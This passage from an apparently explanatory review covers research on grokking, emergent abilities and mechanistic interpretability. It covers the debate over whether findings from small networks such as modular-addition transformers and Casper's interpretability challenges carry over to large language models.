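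| Question type | Single / inferred facts before | Single / inferred facts after | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (are two places in the same country?) | 120 / 60 | 1,000 / 8,000 | 8 |
| Composition (chains of relations) | 200 / 100 | 800 / 5,000 | 6.25 |

They then trained an eight-layer model from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. The hardest test used facts that the model had seen individually but never in a training question. Accuracy on comparison questions was 96%, against 59% for the model trained without the added data, and the paper reports a late jump in accuracy. Accuracy on composition questions was only 7%, with no late jump, although it was 93% when the facts had appeared in other training questions.

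The comparison result looks like the same phenomenon that Power and colleagues found. The model trained on a fixed set of examples and succeeded on held-out questions of the same kind only late, after heavy repetition. At 512 examples per step, 300,000 steps would take the model through 9,000 examples about 17,000 times. The task is also rather like a small addition table, because the model has to store one attribute for each place and apply a fixed rule to two of them. We can't infer much from this about a model that reads its text once.

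I'm also not convinced that the ratio is what matters. The comparison data grew fifty-fold, from 180 facts to 9,000, while the ratio grew sixteen-fold, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of the ratio. Composition still failed at ratios well above the supposed threshold, so a high ratio isn't enough.

### Whether the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a sudden jump can come from the way researchers score a model. Suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that only a completely correct answer counts. If the errors are independent,

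accuracy ≈ pᴸ.

If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with independent probability p, raising p in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 17% to 59%. The score stays low and then rises sharply, even though the model improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps between small and large models became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, came from two all-or-nothing scores.

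Their argument is about model size, but the formula applies equally well to training time. It doesn't account for grokking in modular addition, where the answer is a single token and the test loss also drops late. But it fits the gradual progress that Nanda and colleagues measured before their network's accuracy jumped.

The OLMoE study is the most exposed to the objection. Li and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of test loss, arguing that many tasks have no single correct wording, and they give no continuous version of those scores. Abramov and colleagues also report accuracy, so their 7% on composition questions could in principle hide partial progress on longer answers.

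Muckatira and colleagues also checked a continuous measure, the gap between the log-probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For "this sketch" and similar pairs, the gap rose from −2.34 at step 200 to −0.82 at step 400, 0.57 at step 600 and 3.12 at step 2,000, so the improvement is real but fairly gradual. This check doesn't test the delay, because they report one gap for each phenomenon at each step without separating exposed from unexposed pairs.

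Other work suggests the objection doesn't apply in every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, and performance still rose sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic among the tasks where the jump in performance remains after a change of metric.

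Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed, even when they used a continuous error score. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a plot with one run per size could jump from the failing cluster to the successful one. This variation between runs matches the sensitivity to seeds in Ootani's experiments, and it is a reason for caution about the main OLMoE result, which follows a single training run.

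### What watching a training run can't show

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) uses a model simple enough to analyse mathematically and separates three events: fitting the training data, learning a useful feature, and reaching high test accuracy. The gaps between these events can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar. Researchers can identify the cause only by changing something and seeing whether the curve changes.

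Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked the training of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During a short window of training, some of its attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, its score on the BLiMP grammar benchmark rose sharply. Both transitions also appeared in continuous measures.

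The attention pattern formed before the grammatical abilities, which suggests that it made them possible, but some third change could have caused both. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models with a penalty on attention between related words, and the more complex grammatical abilities did not develop. This result is much better evidence than the order alone, but it doesn't prove that the pattern works in the way they describe, because the penalty may also have blocked other uses of the same attention.

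Observation alone would have misled the researchers about the pattern's role. Among models trained normally with different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with grammatical ability, which might have suggested that it was irrelevant. Rewarding the pattern throughout training helped at first but made the model worse later, so a stronger pattern was not always better. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model, though the advantage faded with longer training.

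Nobody has done the equivalent for the delays in pretraining. Li and colleagues did not alter the routing during training to see whether benchmark accuracy changed as a result. Muckatira and colleagues could delete a random half of the exposed phrases from the training text and train again. If the model then learned the pairs from the deleted phrases as late as the unexposed ones, exposure to the phrases would be the cause of the earlier learning. If it still learned them early, the more likely cause would be that their words are common.

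## The dispute over reasoning from small tasks to large models

Small networks gave researchers useful hints about language models but also some wrong expectations, such as that Llama-3.1-8B would add months by moving around the circle in which it represents them. Researchers disagree about whether this mixed record justifies more work on small tasks. Most of the argument concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the steps a network takes to compute its answers.

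### The case for starting small

Defenders like small tasks because they know the right answer in advance, can repeat a run with little compute, and can sometimes prove theorems about the result. *The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM* compares modular arithmetic and other toy problems to Mendel's peas, whose traits he could isolate and count, and to laboratory mice, which make controlled interventions possible. The essay acknowledges that many treatments work in mice but fail in people. Clinical trials reveal which ones fail, but interpretability researchers have few comparable ways to check whether findings from small networks hold in large models.

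The Alignment Research Center makes a different argument in presenting *AlgZoo*, its collection of models with fewer than 1,500 weights. It says the field isn't close to fully understanding even models of this size, and it thinks that fully understanding a few hundred weights probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand billions. On this view, understanding small models is necessary for understanding large ones, but success with small models wouldn't necessarily carry over.

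### Casper's objections and the replies

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, criticised the field's reliance on toy tasks in a series of posts in 2023. One of his objections was that researchers choose their own tasks and the papers he reviewed didn't explain those choices, so a group could have tried several tasks and reported the one that worked. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper calls this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

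Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular addition study, agrees that the task was unusually easy to reverse-engineer. He sees this as an advantage because he thinks the paper's main achievement was to prove that reverse engineering is possible at all. One easy case is enough to prove that, but not to show how often the same methods would work on a task that somebody else had picked.

Casper also objects that the solutions are too simple. He argues that nobody needs a neural network for a task if a person can easily write the program, and he expects the failures of advanced systems to have more complicated causes. A commenter replied that solving toy problems has often led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper answered that these toy problems are a fundamentally easier kind of problem. He compared solving them to writing simple algorithms by hand, such as modular addition, and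 calling it progress towards software that writes programs automatically.

His objection is only partly right about modular addition. A programmer could do the task in one line, but the trained network used rotations, which Nanda calls unexpected. One researcher who worked out how a network with a single hidden layer does the addition was surprised that the field had needed 18 months to work it out. The delay suggests that the mechanism was far from obvious, but it is also discouraging for efforts to explain larger networks.

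The objection about labour is that people had to come up with each explanation themselves. Casper argued in 2023 that the field should concentrate on automating this step. One commenter thought full automation was too high a bar and asked only that human labour grow much more slowly than the network. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues had roughly 230,000 weights, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 35,000 times as many. If explaining the smaller model took a month, explaining the larger one would take almost 3,000 years with labour proportional to size, but less than two months with labour proportional to the logarithm of size.

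Finally, Casper complained that the research had produced no tools that engineers would prefer to their existing ones. Posting as scasper, he wrote of "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems". Commenters replied that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can prove useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper himself said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that engineers benefit from theoretical and exploratory work, even if indirectly. He also wrote that Nanda and colleagues had left little room for doubt about how their network worked. But he objected that exploratory work made up most of the field's effort, and he wanted researchers to say plainly when they were doing it.

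Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and reject mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They say it has failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave because it rests on a flawed assumption.

### How Nanda's position changed

Nanda later said he was proud of the modular addition paper but that people often overrate it. He thought they paid too much attention to the particular algorithm and the explanation of grokking, and noted that some details of even this small network remained unexplained. He disagreed with a reader who called the paper some of the most significant work on AI safety in years.

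Nanda has also called it a crucial mistake to build elegant theories on toy models without checking them on real language models. One reader replied that a toy model might have properties that today's language models lack but later ones will have. That is possible, but nobody can test it until the later models exist.

Nanda's hopes for the field have since narrowed. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, reports that Nanda considers his most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In late 2025, his team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now works on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks that stand in for those problems.

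The Google DeepMind team still allows research driven by curiosity, but recommends a realistic setting, a time limit and a final proxy task to validate the result. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. By these standards, a new study of modular addition would need a strong reason to begin with a toy network, and would later need to test its findings outside that network.

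A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises keeping interpretability's tools while judging them by a chosen performance measure. A method could indeed improve such a measure without anyone learning how the network works. But the argument about Newton and Darwin gives little help in choosing projects, because it would justify almost any of them.

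Casper and Nanda agree on more than the dispute suggests. Both co-wrote the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *Open Problems* says that the methods need conceptual and practical improvements and that researchers must still work out how best to apply them to specific goals.

### A hidden rule in a digit classifier

Casper also set a test in which the people explaining the network hadn't chosen the task. He trained a small network to label MNIST digits 1 or 0 by a secret rule, which gave each label to about half of the images, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. The network labelled 95.6% of the test images correctly.

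Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it. They found that 48 of the 200 neurons in one layer responded to images resembling a particular handwritten 1, and 31 responded to images resembling its negative, with black and white swapped. The other 121 had no effect. If either group responded strongly, the network labeled the image 1.

They summarised this in a score. They subtracted a medium grey from each pixel of the handwritten 1, multiplied the result by the same pixel of the image being labelled, and added up the products. Images whose scores fell in a middle band got label 0. This rule matched the network's own labels 96.2% of the time.

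Casper's secret rule used the total pixel-by-pixel difference from the same handwritten 1. Images with a small or large difference got label 1, and those in between got label 0. This looks like a different rule, but the two nearly coincide. Let t be a pixel of the handwritten 1 and x the same pixel of another image, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If t is exactly 0 or 1, then

|x − t| = t − 2x(t − ½).

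The difference summed over all pixels is therefore a constant minus twice the solvers' score, so a middle band of one is also a middle band of the other. The two differ only because of grey pixels, which are mostly at the edges of the pen stroke.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also intervened on the network by switching off the neurons for the negative. They first set the neurons to zero, but the network then gave almost every image label 1. When they instead set each neuron to its lowest observed value, accuracy fell to chance on images resembling the negative and barely changed on the others. In a stricter test, they replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on another image that their explanation treated as equivalent. This left 93% to 94% of the labels unchanged.

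Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. His one reservation was that another person used his published hint, the handwritten 1, to find the rule by experimenting with the model, without any mechanistic analysis. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. Their account of the neurons is also stronger evidence than the rule alone, because the interventions confirmed its predictions.

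### A rule that nobody recovered

Casper's other challenge used a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. The model trained on half of the pairs and classified 97.3% of the others correctly. The secret rule combined comparisons such as x² < 200√y with the remainder when x to the power 1.5, rounded down, is divided by 8. The rule puts (9, 16) in class 0 and (10, 16) in class 1.

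In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network assigns the classes but didn't find the rule. They argued that recovering it would be intractable because the network never learned it. Almost all of the computation happened in the embeddings, and the network seemed to classify new pairs by interpolating from nearby ones. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He concluded that if networks generally interpolate, researchers shouldn't expect to find algorithms like the one for modular addition inside them.

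The design of the rule probably made this outcome more likely. Each comparison is between a quantity that depends on x and one that depends on y, and the remainder depends on x alone. A network with a separate embedding for each number can store all of these quantities as tables. The formula x to the power 1.5 can't be recovered from the entries of a table, because many other formulas would produce the same entries. The challenge proves that a network can do well without containing the rule behind its labels. We can't tell from one example how common this is in networks trained on text or images.

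*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a second analysis of the same transformer, described the process rather differently, as Casper remarked in a comment. The two careful analyses produced different explanations even though the rule was known and the network was tiny.

### Several explanations for one network

An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one the evidence permits. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the intervention tests.

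The parity of two bits shows how a network can seem to run either of two different programs. One program checks whether at least one bit is on and whether both are on, then outputs yes if only the first condition is true. The other checks whether only the first bit is on and whether only the second is on, then outputs yes if either condition is true. The two programs give the same output for all four inputs. Their intermediate values differ when both bits are on, but if a network's activity contains all four of these values, researchers can find evidence for either program.

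Researchers know the correct output for every input in a small task, but they don't know which algorithm the network should contain. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms arose from this gap, which weakens the claim that small tasks provide a known answer for checking methods. How much the gap matters depends on the purpose. Two explanations are equally useful for controlling a network if they lead to the same predictions about every input and intervention. The choice between explanations becomes a problem when they lead to different predictions about untested situations.

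A stricter way to check an explanation is to use it in a proof of the network's accuracy. Researchers can prove a small network's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it lets them treat many inputs together. Gross and colleagues (2024) used this idea to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Yip and colleagues (2024) applied it to a pizza network, explaining its hidden layer as a form of numerical integration in which each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle under a curve.

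A proof of this kind can't overstate the network's accuracy, because it must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. That assumption also makes such proofs hard to extend to large models. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but the proof must allow for a total of 1. In a deep network, these allowances grow from layer to layer until the bound guarantees nothing. A bound on accuracy also doesn't show that the explanation behind it is the only one that works.

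### Looking for structure beyond the answers

Mathematicians would like to learn things from a neural network that it was never taught. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues tested whether this is possible in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), using addition modulo various numbers, permutations, and the rotations and reflections of polygons. They looked in the networks for three facts about these operations that any mathematician would notice.

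Kvinge and colleagues tested whether networks learn that addition is commutative, meaning that a + b equals b + a. Early in training on addition modulo 100, the networks' answers to a + b and b + a agreed more often than their answers to other pairs of problems with equal sums, and the agreement rose faster. The internal activity for these mirrored problems was also more similar. When the researchers removed every problem containing a particular number from the training set, the networks still gave matching answers to mirrored problems with that number more often than chance, though the agreement didn't improve with training. Kvinge and colleagues consider each of these tests weak evidence and say that the networks' concept of commutativity isn't robust.

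Another fact a network could learn is that adding 0 changes nothing. Accuracy on sums with 0 followed overall accuracy, and no network could reliably add 0 to a number it had never seen. That failure was almost inevitable because the networks receive numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it is better evidence about the encoding than about whether they treat 0 as special. The group also points out that this fact helps with only 199 of the 10,000 sums at modulus 100, whereas the fact that order doesn't matter helps with all of them.

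They also looked for subgroups, smaller sets that are closed under the operation, such as the even numbers modulo 100. Probes could often detect whether both inputs belonged to a subgroup, and were more accurate than for random sets of the same size. For modular addition, Fourier features alone may explain this. A wave of frequency 50 separates even from odd numbers at modulus 100, while separating out a random set generally takes many frequencies.

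The results also varied between runs, and in some accurate networks the probes did little better than guessing. Transformers trained on reorderings of five objects showed the subgroup when they took more than 100 passes through the data to learn the task, but not when they learned it in 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues find that small algorithmic tasks are more sensitive to such differences than image tasks such as MNIST, so large models may be less sensitive to them than the small tasks suggest.

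All the researchers knew which structures to look for, and Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that this avoids the main difficulty. Researchers studying a large model also have to work out the right question to ask.

### Word problems modulo 23

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) also contested the step from small tasks to large models in a study of mathematical reasoning. They trained a transformer of GPT-2's design from scratch on computer-generated word problems, with all arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the focus on reasoning instead of calculation with large numbers. The network solved 99% of new problems of the same kind. The researchers probed it and concluded that it works out which quantities it needs before it writes the first step.

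Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, argues that training a transformer on synthetic word problems with arithmetic modulo 23 reveals almost nothing about language models. The problems follow a few sentence templates and often make no sense. Seven children with 20 cookies each have 2 cookies in total, and "more" and "less" no longer match the arithmetic in the usual way. There are only 1,587 possible additions, subtractions and multiplications of two numbers, so high accuracy isn't surprising. Davis also says that a transformer trained only on such text isn't a language model.

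He expected people to reply that he had missed the point, because the study was meant to examine AI systems in a controlled, idealised setting, as physicists do. He answered that the researchers should then have used abstract equations modulo 23 and said so in the title. He would not have objected to a paper about transformers solving systems of arithmetic constraints.

The modulus matters more for some of the study's claims than for others. Which quantities a solution needs depends on how the problem connects them, and those connections would be the same in ordinary arithmetic. Davis accepts that the network almost always writes the shortest solution, which he finds rather interesting, and he regards the early planning as a consequence. The choice of modulus would be a much greater problem for conclusions about how language models calculate, since Llama does poorly when asked directly for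 remainders.

Davis also suggests that the researchers could have first given every quantity a plausible small value and then written the problem around those values. This would have kept the numbers small without a modulus, and it could have made the problems more realistic while keeping them fully controlled.

### What each side would accept

Casper lists three ways an explanation can be useful. It can lead to new predictions about how a system handles interesting inputs, guide changes to the weights that control what the system does, or let people replace the system with a simpler program. He wants future challenges to go beyond toy tasks. Google DeepMind's approach also compares techniques with simple methods, so a complicated technique that works no better than a prompt would not count as progress.

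Davis would accept a claim limited to the kind of system tested. He also allows one modest inference, that if a small transformer can do something, a language model might be able to do it too. Claims about how language models actually handle word problems would need evidence from problems that resemble real ones.

Defenders of small-task research rely more on follow-up work than on the original study to show whether a finding applies to large models. Nanda wants someone to look for the proposed mechanism in a real language model. The Alignment Research Center would value a full explanation of a tiny model even before any such test, because it thinks the field has to learn to produce such explanations anyway. Neither would abandon small tasks because one finding failed to transfer.

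The two sides can therefore agree on the facts and still judge the same result differently. The experiments on Llama's addition meet Nanda's condition, because researchers tested an idea from small networks inside a real language model. The researchers also made predictions that held in many cases, as Casper asks. But they haven't yet given engineers a tool that works better than simpler methods, the kind of result Casper found missing in 2023.
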